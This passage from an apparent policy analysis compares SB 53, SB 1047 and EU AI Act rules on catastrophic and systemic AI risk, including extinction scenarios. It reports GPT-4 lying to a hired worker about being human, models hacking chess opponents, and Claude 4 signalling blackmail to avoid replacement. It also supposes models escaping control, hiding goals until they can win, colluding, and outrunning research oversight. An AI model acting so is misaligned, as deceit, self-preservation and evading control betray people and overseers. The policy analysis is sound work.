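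SB 53 probably excludes the earlier example of an AI agent that misjudges a valve in a chemical plant and kills 200 people. A provider following the Code would have major accidents on its list of examples from the start. It would have to analyze the risk, but might still conclude that it was not systemic, for instance if ordinary control software was just as likely to make the same mistake.

Carey, working from a draft of the Code, warned that companies would concentrate on risks they could measure technically. He pointed out that the drafters had moved fundamental rights out of the list of risks every provider had to consider. The final Code partly supports his warning. Signatories have to look for risks to fundamental rights, but these are not among the four specified risks. The Commission still seems to expect companies to take these rights seriously. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's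 landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, it mentioned threats to fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks shortly before its enforcement powers began in August 2026.

### How a provider decides what is acceptable

Each signatory sets its own acceptance criteria. For the four specified risks, it must define measurable levels, or "tiers", based on what a model can do, including at least one that the current model has not reached. For other risks, it can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

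A model might reach a biological tier if it could guide a student with no laboratory experience through making a known pathogen. The company would describe in advance the safeguards it would need once a model reached that tier. When it assessed a model, it would add a safety margin in case its tests had underestimated the model's abilities or someone got around the safeguards. It could continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it judged the remaining risk acceptable, and it would have to justify that judgment to the AI Office.

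The Code doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. One company might tolerate a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster and another only one in a million, and in principle both could comply if they justified their choices. Companies can express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate" or as ranges of probability and financial damage. A company could also add California's figure of 50 casualties to its criteria.

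Carey objects that this leaves much of the definition of systemic risk to the companies that create the risk. The objection has some merit, since a company under commercial pressure has an obvious reason to find its own model acceptable. But the companies know more about their models than anyone else, and the AI Office can challenge a poor justification. How well this works depends mostly on how closely the AI Office reads what companies submit.

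### A manipulation campaign that injures nobody

The two methods differ most clearly in a case with no casualties. Suppose a political consultancy uses agents built on a frontier model to talk privately with five million voters in the three months before a national election. Each agent learns what its voter cares about, poses as a neighbor or fellow parent, and tells tailored lies to discourage the voter from voting. The campaign persuades 400,000 people to stay home, but it injures nobody and damages no property.

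Under EU law, such a campaign can clearly pose a systemic risk. The agents distort the behavior of a large population through deception and personalized targeting, which closely matches the Code's description of harmful manipulation. Recital 110 also mentions harm to democratic processes. A signatory therefore has to consider this kind of risk before it releases a model, even if nobody has yet tried such a campaign.

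A provider relying on the Act alone would have more room to argue. It might claim that a much weaker model could run the same campaign, so the risk was not specific to high-impact capabilities. That could be a good argument if the weaker model could hold five million convincing conversations. The provider might also claim that a manipulated election has no significant impact on the Union market, but that seems weaker because elected governments make many of the rules that markets depend on.

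The campaign falls outside SB 53 for two separate reasons. It causes no deaths, serious injuries or property damage, and the statute's closed list of incidents does not include lying to voters. Removing the casualty threshold would therefore not bring the campaign within the law. Even if the lies started a riot in which 60 people died, SB 53 would probably not cover it unless the agents had evaded the control of the developer or the consultancy.

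### A number or a standard?

A numerical threshold is easier to apply than a qualitative standard, but someone can comply with it and still be dangerous. For example, a driver can obey the speed limit in fog and still breach a duty to drive carefully.

The main argument for a number is that people can agree on whether a harm exceeds it. If an attack seriously injures 51 people, neither the company nor the regulator can easily argue that the harm was too small. Companies also know the threshold in advance, and an ambitious regulator cannot quietly change it.

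Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, describe how hard it can be to apply a trigger that has no number. For example, the serious incidents that EU providers must report include breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. To use this as a trigger, a company would have to work out which obligations are relevant, what would breach each of them, and what a breach would look like in its own data. They contrast this with SB 53's figures, which provide clear trigger points.

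A standard can cover serious harms that a count of deaths or dollars would miss. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but stays below both of California's thresholds. A standard can also cover dangers that nobody foresaw when the law passed. The Code encourages signatories to interpret it in light of its purpose because AI is developing so quickly, which helps it cover such dangers.

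The paper by Gomez and colleagues illustrates the trade-off well, but it can't show how often either law would miss something important. They applied criteria they had designed themselves to ten incidents, and they based their criticisms of the two laws largely on the legal texts. They were also studying when an incident should trigger a response, which is a different problem from planning for harm in advance.

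A casualty number is less of an advantage for planning than it seems, because SB 53 also requires the risk to be "foreseeable" and "material", and those words are standards that require judgment too.

The EU's standard is less vague than its critics suggest, because a company that signs the Code knows four of the risks it has to assess, even if it can't be sure how far to look beyond them. Carey applies the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's phrase "empty formula-like obscurity" to the 10^25 threshold, which gives no guidance on what the systemic risks are. Article 3(65) also gives little guidance on its own.

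The two methods can be combined. Gomez and colleagues point to the EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms, which set several smaller thresholds: more than 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients affected, a disruption of more than 24 hours, effects in two or more member states, or a financial impact above €100,000. A similar test for AI could cover the manipulation campaign by counting the people it reached. Legislators would still have to decide whether a voter who heard an AI-generated lie and still voted counts as affected.

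## Were the thresholds written with human extinction in mind?

Some of the people behind these laws clearly had extinction in mind, and California legislators had warnings about it in their briefing papers. But the word "extinction" does not appear in any of the definitions of harm. The thresholds seem to have served instead to reassure people who feared that the laws would cover too much.

The text of a law is the best guide to what its legislators agreed on. A committee analysis, which staff write to brief legislators before a vote, shows which arguments legislators were given, though not which ones persuaded them. A supporter's letter is evidence only of that supporter's reasons.

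### What the bills say

AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the text of SB 1047. The bill's opening findings warn that without proper "human controls", future AI could help people create new threats to public safety, including biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Apart from the phrase "human controls", which could be read as a reference to loss of control, the sentence is about weapons, which people would presumably build and use.

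One of the bill's duties fits that worry better. Before training a model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut down the training, the model, and any copies or modified versions the developer controlled. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described this as a shutdown capability for "rogue models". The duty suggests that legislators took seriously the possibility of a model acting on its own, but it doesn't prove that they feared extinction, since a shutdown switch would also help against a human criminal.

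SB 53's findings, which AGORA also reproduces, are more explicit about the concern. They cite catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", including loss of control, but do not specify how much harm a loss of control might do. Another finding is that safety will depend partly on developers taking care in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks". A developer could read that as calling for extraordinary care or for much less, depending on whether they think extinction is foreseeable.

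Neither of New York's definitions mentions extinction. The current definition is weak evidence of what New York sponsors such as Alex Bores intended, because the state took it from California as part of the deal with Governor Hochul.

### Who asked for the laws

In California, a bill's author is the legislator who introduces it, and its sponsors are outside groups that back it and often requested it. SB 1047's three sponsors gave quite different reasons for supporting it.

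The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organized the 2023 extinction statement. The statement ranks extinction "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The Center quoted it in a letter supporting SB 1047, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee printed the letter in April 2024. This is the most direct link between the statement and the bill. The letter also cited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR had warned that developers of models more capable than GPT-4 now had to check whether the models could copy themselves unaided or cause catastrophic harm, because it was "no longer obvious that they won't be able to".

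Economic Security California Action was more concerned with competition. It complained that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models, and it wanted the bill to guarantee start-ups fair and transparent prices. Encode Justice, the remaining sponsor, argued for testing and cybersecurity. It pointed out that President Biden's executive order on AI had already treated such models as a matter of national security and public safety.

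Wiener, the bill's author, made a milder case than the Center for AI Safety and did not mention extinction in his statement to the committees. He praised what AI could do for medicine, wildfire forecasting and clean power, and recalled the harm from "the unchecked growth of new technology" over the previous decade. He wanted guardrails so that AI would improve people's lives "without compromising safety or security". According to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, he called the bill a "commonsense measure" that turned large AI companies' existing commitments into law. His statement to the committees on SB 53 a year later was about innovation and responsible practices, and it did not mention extinction either.

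A campaign page for the bill, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, likewise appealed to "public safety and national security". It described the bill's safeguards as a way to prevent "societal-scale catastrophes", which echoes the 2023 statement, but it left out the word "extinction". Supporters may have thought the word would put legislators off. They may also have thought the threat of a biological attack was reason enough to pass the bill.

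Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, but the Center for AI Safety Action Fund did not. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the wider coalition included two groups whose names indicate a concern with extinction, the Existential Risk Observatory and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. It also included the state's labor federation, an ironworkers' council, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction. We can't tell from a list of supporters why each group backed the bill, but other provisions may have appealed to these groups. For example, the bill protected whistleblowers and gave labor organizations three of the 14 seats on a body that would plan a public computing cluster.

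### Extinction in the briefing papers

Legislative staff were bolder than Wiener. In April 2024, California Senate Judiciary Committee staff wrote that regulation was especially urgent because of "the existential risks that many believe unfettered AI advancement poses". They quoted the 2023 statement and noted that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, had signed it.

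The staff also reminded senators that the legislature had endorsed the Asilomar Principles in 2018. These are 23 principles for AI that researchers and others had discussed at a California conference the year before, and one of their aims is to recognize that the risks of AI are "potentially catastrophic or existential". But the staff described SB 1047's central focus as the harm that powerful models could cause "in the hands of malicious actors". This describes people misusing a model, which is a different problem from a model that nobody could control.

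The clearest statement came two months later, in a June 2024 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The analysis began with an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, which listed dangers ranging from worsening inequality to "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". The committee repeated those last words as its own description of the problem and called the amended bill "a strong framework for effective oversight" in response to it.

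This is strong evidence that the people who prepared the bill for a vote connected it with extinction, but weaker evidence that the harm threshold was written with extinction in mind. The same analysis proposed counting mass casualties in more of the bill's provisions, but the committee said it was rewriting the definition to simplify the bill's language and close loopholes.

By September 2025, extinction received less attention. The 2023 statement appears in one sentence of the Assembly committee's 29-page analysis of SB 53, at the end of the passage on loss of control.

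### Why have a threshold at all?

People who feared extinction didn't necessarily want a high threshold. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems and asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". The institute supported SB 1047 but asked Wiener to remove the $500 million threshold for cyberattacks and autonomous crime. It told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the figure was "remarkably high" and would be extremely hard to assess in early testing. It argued that if a model could help someone attack critical infrastructure, the developer should reduce that danger whether or not the damage would verifiably exceed $500 million.

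The bill's defenders used the threshold to reassure critics. The campaign page introduced its list of harms by stating that the bill "only addresses extreme risks". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that the requirements were "not onerous", partly because the bill would forbid the use of a model "only in extreme cases" involving mass casualties or massive economic damage. In July 2025, the committee defended SB 53's high threshold in much the same way.

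The threshold therefore seems to work like the deductible on a house insurance policy. An insurer sets a deductible to avoid paying for every broken window, and nobody can infer from its size how bad a fire the homeowner fears. Similarly, a legislator could choose a figure of 50 or 100 casualties to keep ordinary accidents out of the law, whether the worst case they had in mind was a chemical attack on a subway or human extinction.

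### The charge that the risks were speculative

Critics often object that laws like these address speculative or even science-fiction dangers. SB 1047's supporters conceded part of this. The campaign page described the bill's targets as "extreme capabilities that models currently do not possess". The Assembly committee wrote that the bill was about models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", and considered it possible but unlikely that the model then behind ChatGPT could cause a critical harm.

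In an answer printed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, Wiener said that nobody could rule out the danger without testing. More computing power predictably improves a model's average performance, he said, but its performance on any one task is harder to predict. The largest models at the time had probably used about 10^25 operations, and safety tests on them had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities. A model ten times larger might have such capabilities, so testing it before release was prudent. The committee also quoted the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which argued that waiting for concrete harms would "almost certainly result in regulation being too late". These are good reasons to test a model, but they don't show how likely a catastrophe is.

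Some of SB 1047's best-known opponents made the narrower complaint that it expected developers to foresee how their models would be used. Fei-Fei Li, an AI expert at Stanford, objected that the bill would harm "budding coders and entrepreneurs" by making them "predict every possible use of their model", according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers would be liable for "failing to foresee and block any harmful use of their models by others". Someone could make this complaint and still accept that AI might cause a catastrophe.

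Brookings considers Li's claim a misunderstanding, because the bill applied only to developers who spent enormous sums on training. The bill also did not require those developers to have perfect foresight. An earlier draft required "reasonable assurance" of safety, which it distinguished from full or practical certainty, and the final version required only reasonable care.

The start-up accelerator Y Combinator went further than Li and promoted the idea that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". This was based on a provision, later removed, that required developers to submit safety documents under penalty of perjury. In a letter to Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Wiener replied that "[g]ood faith mistakes are not perjury" and that wrong predictions about a model's performance aren't either. He was right about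 the law, since California can convict someone of perjury only if they knew their statement was false.

The trade associations acknowledged that some AI models could be dangerous. In both 2024 and 2025, a coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce criticized the bills for neglecting "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models". That may have been partly a debating point, but it makes the dispute one about which models are dangerous.

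By September 2025, there was more evidence about loss of control, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set some of it out:

- During testing, GPT-4 tried to hire a person online to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots off a website. When asked if it was a bot, it claimed to be a human with poor eyesight.
- AI models that were losing at chess sometimes tried to cheat by hacking the opposing program to make it forfeit.
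- Researchers told a version of Anthropic's Claude 4 that it would soon be replaced, and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model indicated that it intended to blackmail the engineer.

The committee acknowledged that all of this happened in research settings. Its analysis cited the extinction statement but still classed loss of control among the "less-established" and "more speculative" risks. The critics also used the word "speculative."

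The committee did not think this settled the matter. It borrowed the term "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led. If legislators act on limited evidence, their rules may be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for better evidence, they may leave society unprepared or act too late to reduce the risk at all. The possibility of extinction makes waiting especially dangerous, because nobody would be left to apply the lesson.

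### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though he shared its concern about catastrophe. In his veto message, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and thought California might well need to act alone if Congress did nothing.

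He objected first that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, yet applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one.

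Suppose a hospital uses a small model to decide which emergency patients to treat first, and an office uses a very large one to summarize emails. By Newsom's reasoning, the hospital's model probably deserves the stricter rules, because its mistakes could kill someone. SB 1047 would have covered only the office's model. Someone worried about extinction could reasonably accept that, because the large model, if it is capable enough to break into other computers, might be dangerous even while it summarizes emails. Whether to regulate by use or by capability depends a lot on which danger a legislator has in mind.

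Newsom's other main objection was about evidence. He wanted a solution based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning a study of what AI can do and how fast it is improving. He pointed to work under way at the U.S. AI Safety Institute and to his own agencies' analyses of threats to California's critical infrastructure. This objection comes closest to the charge of speculation, but he was asking for better evidence about the dangers before the state chose its rules, not calling them unreal.

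### How the California Report changed the question

After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its three leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* appeared in June 2025.

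The group advised focusing on marginal risk, so the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection asked which risks are especially concerning and whether there is evidence that a large developer's model could cause them.

The risk of extinction from a loss of control easily passes the test of marginal risk. A search engine cannot evade its developer, so all of the danger from a model that can is new. The demand for evidence is much harder to meet. Investigators can estimate the effects of a worse cyberattack or epidemic by studying past ones, but they have no past human extinction to study.

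Because the evidence was weak, the group wanted more to be collected. It compared AI developers with the tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it. AI companies know more than anyone else about their models' capabilities and risks, so the group wanted policymakers and outside experts to have access to that knowledge. It recommended that developers report harmful incidents and that users be able to report them voluntarily. It also suggested protecting employees who raise concerns about dangerous conduct, even if the conduct is legal.

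The report addressed misalignment, warning that sufficiently capable AI systems "may develop deceptive behaviors to achieve their objectives", including ways of getting around human oversight. The committee quoted this warning to explain why SB 53 makes large developers tell the state about risks from models they use internally.

SB 53 adopted much of the group's program. In the bill's findings, the legislature praises the group's "sound principles", calls for a "robust and transparent evidence environment", and gives greater transparency as its aim. SB 1047 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but SB 53 has no such ban. People who fear extinction might accept this change if they think the main problem is ignorance, since a government that learns of a danger early can still pass stricter rules. They are less likely to accept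 it if they expect the first serious failure to cause extinction.

The legislature did not follow all of the group's advice. The report cautioned against scope thresholds based on company size, because small firms such as the Chinese company DeepSeek can build powerful models, but SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with high revenue. The group had also emphasized independent evaluation, but legislators dropped a provision that would have required independent audits starting in 2030. Newsom signed SB 53 even though it does not really answer his objection about scope. Its duties still depend on computing power and revenue, regardless of where people use the model.

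### Intention, accusation and effect

The claim that these laws were meant to advance concerns about extinction is partly true. It fits the Center for AI Safety Action Fund well, the Assembly's June 2024 analysis fairly well, and Economic Security California Action poorly, given that group's interest in the price of cloud computing. It also fits SB 1047 better than SB 53. SB 53 names loss of control in its findings, but the sponsor most closely tied to the extinction statement was no longer a sponsor, and supporters could cite the governor's own experts.

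The phrase is hard to defend as an accusation that supporters hid their real purpose behind talk of public safety. The Senate committee printed the extinction statement in a public document almost six months before the veto, and the Assembly committee cited it in 2024 and 2025. A fairer criticism is that the campaign page didn't mention extinction, so a voter who read only that page would not have learned that it was one sponsor's leading concern.

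A developer or judge applying SB 53 has to start with its definition of catastrophic risk and cannot use letters from the bill's sponsors to add to it. If the definition covers extinction, it does so even if most of the legislators who voted for it were thinking about cyberattacks and nerve gas.

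## Would a risk of human extinction meet these definitions?

Human extinction would meet SB 53's harm threshold of more than 50 deaths. It would also meet any other casualty threshold a legislature could choose, because such thresholds set a minimum and no maximum. Researchers often set the minimum much higher. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that their models are safe, cites a definition of catastrophic harm that starts at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths as an example. Extinction would meet all of these definitions, and California's lower figure also covers smaller disasters.

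A 50-casualty threshold is a minimum, so it does not exclude extinction, but the number of casualties is only one part of the definition. The harm also has to come from a single incident of a listed kind, the risk has to be foreseeable and material, and the developer's own model has to contribute. An extinction scenario could still fail one of these tests. No court has ruled on any of them, so how they apply to a particular scenario is a matter of legal interpretation.

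The statute's grammar leaves room to argue about whether the deaths must come from a single incident. The words "arising from a single incident" come right after the clause on property damage. Goodwin applies them to deaths as well. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, labels deaths (a) and property damage (b) and puts the phrase after (b), which leaves the point unclear. If the phrase applied only to property damage, deaths would not need to come from a single incident. They would not need to come from a listed incident either, because the list of incidents is attached to the same phrase. A model whose bad medical advice killed 51 patients over ten years would then pose a catastrophic risk. Legislators who had just shortened the list of crimes are very unlikely to have meant that, so Goodwin's reading is probably right.

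### An engineered pandemic

Suppose a small group wants to kill everyone and uses a frontier model to design a virus deadlier and more contagious than any in nature. The model explains why their experiments fail and how to fix them. They release the virus in several cities on the same day, and nobody survives.

This scenario fits SB 53 well. The model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon, and a coordinated release on one day looks like a single incident. The exclusion for public information shouldn't apply, since nobody had published the design. The statute's definition also closely matches Chin's description of weapons risks as having a direct path to harm, in which a model has a dangerous capability, someone releases an agent, and people die.

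Whether the risk is foreseeable and material is harder to say, because nobody has carried out such an attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides a biological attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. An attacker has to get through all of them, so the probabilities multiply. With a 50 percent chance at each stage, a group would succeed about 1.6 percent of the time. If a model made the first stage certain, the group's chance of success would only double, to about 3.1 percent.

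The evidence on how much models help is mixed. Anterola and colleagues report that models already help a great deal with information, but that measured help with a whole attack remains low and uncertain. They cite a 2024 experiment by RAND, a research organization, which found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with and without the models of the time. They also warn that lab automation and biological design tools are lowering the practical barriers. As a precaution, Anthropic has treated its models since Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A developer that takes such a precaution would find it hard to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

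The developer doesn't have to find extinction itself foreseeable. Suppose it estimates a 2 percent chance that someone will use its model to kill more than 50 people with a pathogen, and thinks that one such attack in 200 would kill everyone. The chance of extinction is then 1 in 10,000, which may be too small to be material on its own. But the 2 percent risk is very likely material, and it includes the attacks that would kill everyone. The nesting argument is strongest for pathogens, because small attacks and extinction would come about in the same way.

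EU law gives the same result more easily, since biological attacks are among the Code of Practice's specified risks. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), also lists features that help a provider recognize a systemic risk. Two of these features, that a few people can cause disproportionate harm and that the harm may be permanent, apply to an extinction-level pandemic.

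### A model that escapes and attacks

In another scenario, a developer trains a model that ends up pursuing a goal nobody intended. The model behaves well in tests, then copies itself onto outside computers. Over the next year it makes money, takes over factories and power stations, and kills the people who might shut it down, until no humans are left.

The model has evaded its developer's control, which is on SB 53's list. Its attacks would probably also qualify as unsupervised cyberattacks and murders. The developer contributed by building it. If a second company's model joined in, both developers' models could qualify, because the statute doesn't require a sole cause. (The Code of Practice lists a tendency to collude with other AI systems among the possible sources of systemic risk.)

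Deaths from a year of attacks in many countries can all arise from a single incident, because the statute lets the model's escape be the incident. Even if a developer argued that each attack was a separate incident, a violent extinction would almost certainly include one large enough to qualify. To kill eight billion people without killing more than 50 in any one attack, the model would need at least 160 million attacks.

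The risk is more likely to fail the requirement that it be "foreseeable and material". Smaller attacks make an engineered pandemic easier to foresee, but an AI takeover may have no smaller version, because a model that expects to be shut down if caught has a reason to hurt nobody until it can win. The developer may therefore have to estimate the chance of a takeover directly, with little evidence, and a developer that put the chance at 1 in 10,000 might not count the risk. Others would reply that less capable models will probably try to escape first and fail, which would provide evidence. The statute also supports their view, since legislators are unlikely to have listed evasion of control if they thought nobody could foresee it.

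Under the Code, the provider has to assess loss of control whether or not it expects anyone to die.

### Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose control of their civilization without any model escaping. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on what they want. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to labor. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

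If AI did most of this work better and more cheaply, companies that kept people in charge would lose to companies that didn't. Wages would shrink, so people would have less influence over what the economy produces. Governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and so have less need to listen to their citizens. Protecting people through one institution would mean relying more on another that is weakening for the same reasons.

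They describe two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people live comfortably but no longer have much say over their future. In "absolute disempowerment", AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford to live. They think this could plausibly end in human extinction, and that it could happen even if each AI system did what its owner asked.

The comfortable outcome would not meet SB 53's size threshold, since nobody dies and property may even gain value. Kulveit and colleagues would still call it an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have permanently lost the ability to choose its future.

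The deadly outcome would meet the death threshold but probably fail most of the other tests. Suppose billions of people starve over 30 years because AI-run companies have bought up the farmland. Buying land is neither a cyberattack nor a murder, and no model would have built a weapon or evaded anyone's control. It would also be hard to say when the incident took place or which developer's model contributed to it. Thousands of companies would have used models from several developers, and each developer could argue that if it had withdrawn its model, customers would have switched to another. Chin calls risks like this "multi-agent", meaning nobody can trace the harm to a single agent.

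Foreseeing the danger would require information that developers don't have and can't get by testing their own models. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the account by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, and points out that both assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose influence. The argument would be much weaker if progress stalled while companies still needed human workers. SB 53's omission of the scenario won't trouble people who expect such a stall, but it is probably the most serious gap in the definition for those who think the scenario likely. SB 1047's catch-all for harms of comparable severity might have covered the deadly outcome,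 but only if someone could show that a covered model had caused or materially enabled it.

The EU definition fits much better, because harm to society as a whole counts and the Code gives concentration of power as an example. The definition also requires that the impact can spread across the value chain, which fits this scenario very well, though it fits epidemics poorly, because the harm here spreads as companies build on the models. But the Code's specified risk of loss of control concerns people losing the ability to direct "a model", and in this scenario everyone can still direct their own. A provider would therefore have to identify this risk itself, and might then conclude that its model added little to the risk.

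### AI research that outruns its overseers

Suppose a developer uses its models to do its AI research. At first, people check every experiment. As the number of experiments grows, they instead read summaries written by other models and approve nearly everything. After several generations of models, nobody at the company can tell what goal the newest one is pursuing, and that goal turns out to be incompatible with human life.

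Automating research is not on SB 53's list, even if it badly weakens oversight. The definition applies to what the final model does. If that model escapes its developer's control and kills people, this is much like the previous scenario. But if managers had willingly handed over the decisions, it is debatable whether the model evaded their control, since they had stopped exercising it. The provision on crimes without meaningful human oversight might still apply if the model deliberately killed people. It fits less well if people died as a side effect, for example because the model covered farmland with power plants.

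The scope threshold is also a problem, because the incident has to involve a "frontier model". AI researchers might well find ways to train models with less compute. If the company trained the final model from scratch with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, that model would not be a frontier model. The company could then argue that the catastrophe fell outside the definition, even though a frontier model had designed the model that caused it.

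The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, and it names models that create or improve other models as a possible cause of loss of control. A provider therefore has to consider this process before anything goes wrong.

### The four scenarios compared

The table assumes that each scenario ends in extinction. A plain "yes" follows from the law's text and the facts of the scenario, and every other answer is a legal interpretation. New York's answers should match California's. New York has also adopted California's definition of a reportable incident, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

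| Test | Engineered pandemic | Escaped model that attacks | Gradual loss of influence | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 casualties | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Single incident | Probably, the release | Probably, the escape or one large attack | Probably not | Arguable, depending on how the final model causes the deaths |
| Listed kind of incident | Yes, help with a weapon | Yes, evading control | Probably not | Probably, if the model evades control or commits murder |
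| Foreseeable and material | Probably, because smaller attacks are | Disputed | Disputed, and hard for one developer to judge | Disputed |
| One developer's frontier model contributes | Probably | Probably | Arguable, since many models share the blame | Probably, unless the final model falls below the computing threshold |
| Catastrophic risk under SB 53 | Probably | Probably, if the risk is material | Probably not | Arguable |
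| Systemic risk under EU law | Probably, as a specified risk | Probably, as a specified risk | Arguable, as a risk to society as a whole | Probably, as a cause of loss of control |

### No extra weight for extinction

Even when extinction falls within SB 53's definition, it counts no more than a much smaller disaster. Suppose a developer finds two risks in the same model. There is a 10 percent chance that an unsupervised agent will attack a hospital network and kill 60 people, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model will escape and kill all eight billion people alive. Multiplying each probability by the number of deaths gives 6 expected deaths for the hospital attack and 800,000 for the escape, more than 130,000 times as many.

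SB 53 puts mass-casualty risks and the risk of human extinction in one category, but it covers only "material" risks, and the risk of extinction might not qualify. A 10 percent chance of disaster is surely material, but a developer could argue that a 1 in 10,000 chance isn't. To decide whether an uncertain event is material to investors, American courts weigh its probability against its size. A court that applied this test to SB 53 would probably find the risk of extinction material. SB 53's finding that developers should take care in proportion to the scale of the risks supports this reading, but the definition itself doesn't mention proportion.

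Suppose the developer can add only one new safeguard. Halving the risk of the hospital attack would save an expected 3 lives, and halving the risk of the escape would save an expected 400,000. The definition gives the developer no reason to prefer the safeguard against the escape.

Other disaster rules also set a low threshold for their top category. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds SB 53's definition consistent with the most severe tier of China's plan for natural disasters, which the paper puts at dozens of casualties or more. A single top tier makes more sense for floods and earthquakes, which are unlikely to kill everyone, than for a technology that might.

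However, a good argument against relying on expected deaths is that they depend on a probability nobody can measure. If the true chance of extinction were 1 in 10 billion, the escape would come to 0.8 expected deaths, and the hospital attack would be the bigger problem. A law that ranked risks by expected deaths could let one speculative number outweigh everything a developer knows. A casualty threshold avoids this, but it also removes the reason to treat extinction as worse.

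The EU's process leaves more room to consider the size of a potential harm. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, providers have to repeat their assessment until every risk is acceptable. Providers set their own criteria for what is acceptable, so one could reasonably require a far lower probability for extinction than for a hospital attack.

### Using expected harm to set thresholds

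Anterola and colleagues have tried to put this kind of reasoning into practice. AI companies publish thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the wording differs so much that outsiders can't easily compare them. The paper proposes common minimum thresholds. For misuse, where a person uses a model to do harm, it calculates expected harm per year:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

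Their largest item is phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up their passwords. They assume 80 million attempts a year without AI. A model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, would add 20 percent, or 16 million. If 12 percent of those succeeded and each success cost $10,000, the added harm would be $19.2 billion. Nine other kinds of attack bring the total to $67.9 billion a year if anyone can build on the model through a public interface.

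The $67.9 billion is far more than SB 53's $1 billion, but the paper warns against treating it as crossing the statutory threshold. It is the sum of a year's attacks, most of them small, while SB 53 requires the damage to come from a single incident. The paper uses the $1 billion only as a rough point of reference.

The figures are also very uncertain. They scale with an estimate of worldwide cybercrime of $500 billion a year, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and most of the other inputs are the researchers' assumptions. The paper calculates that a model would still add $49.9 billion even if it could never complete the simulated corporate break-in used as the main test, so most of the total has little to do with the advanced abilities that frontier AI laws are aimed at.

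The method produced no threshold for biological weapons. Researchers can use past cyberattacks to correct their estimates, but there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks, so the number of attempts, the chance of success and the death toll are all guesses. Since experts can't yet settle on these numbers for an ordinary biological attack, a developer's estimate for one that kills everyone deserves even less trust.

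The method also barely addresses misalignment. It estimates that a model kept inside the company would add less than $10 million a year in harm, because few criminals could get access to it. That may be right for phishing, but a model that does its developer's research, or is trying to escape, could be dangerous before any outsider has used it.

The paper therefore bases its threshold for automated AI research on how fast AI is improving rather than on the amount of harm. Nobody has seen such research happen on a large scale, so there is no basis for estimating the harm, and it could make many other dangers worse at once. New threats might arrive faster than defenses, and people might understand new models less well. A company would cross the threshold if its models improved at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months.

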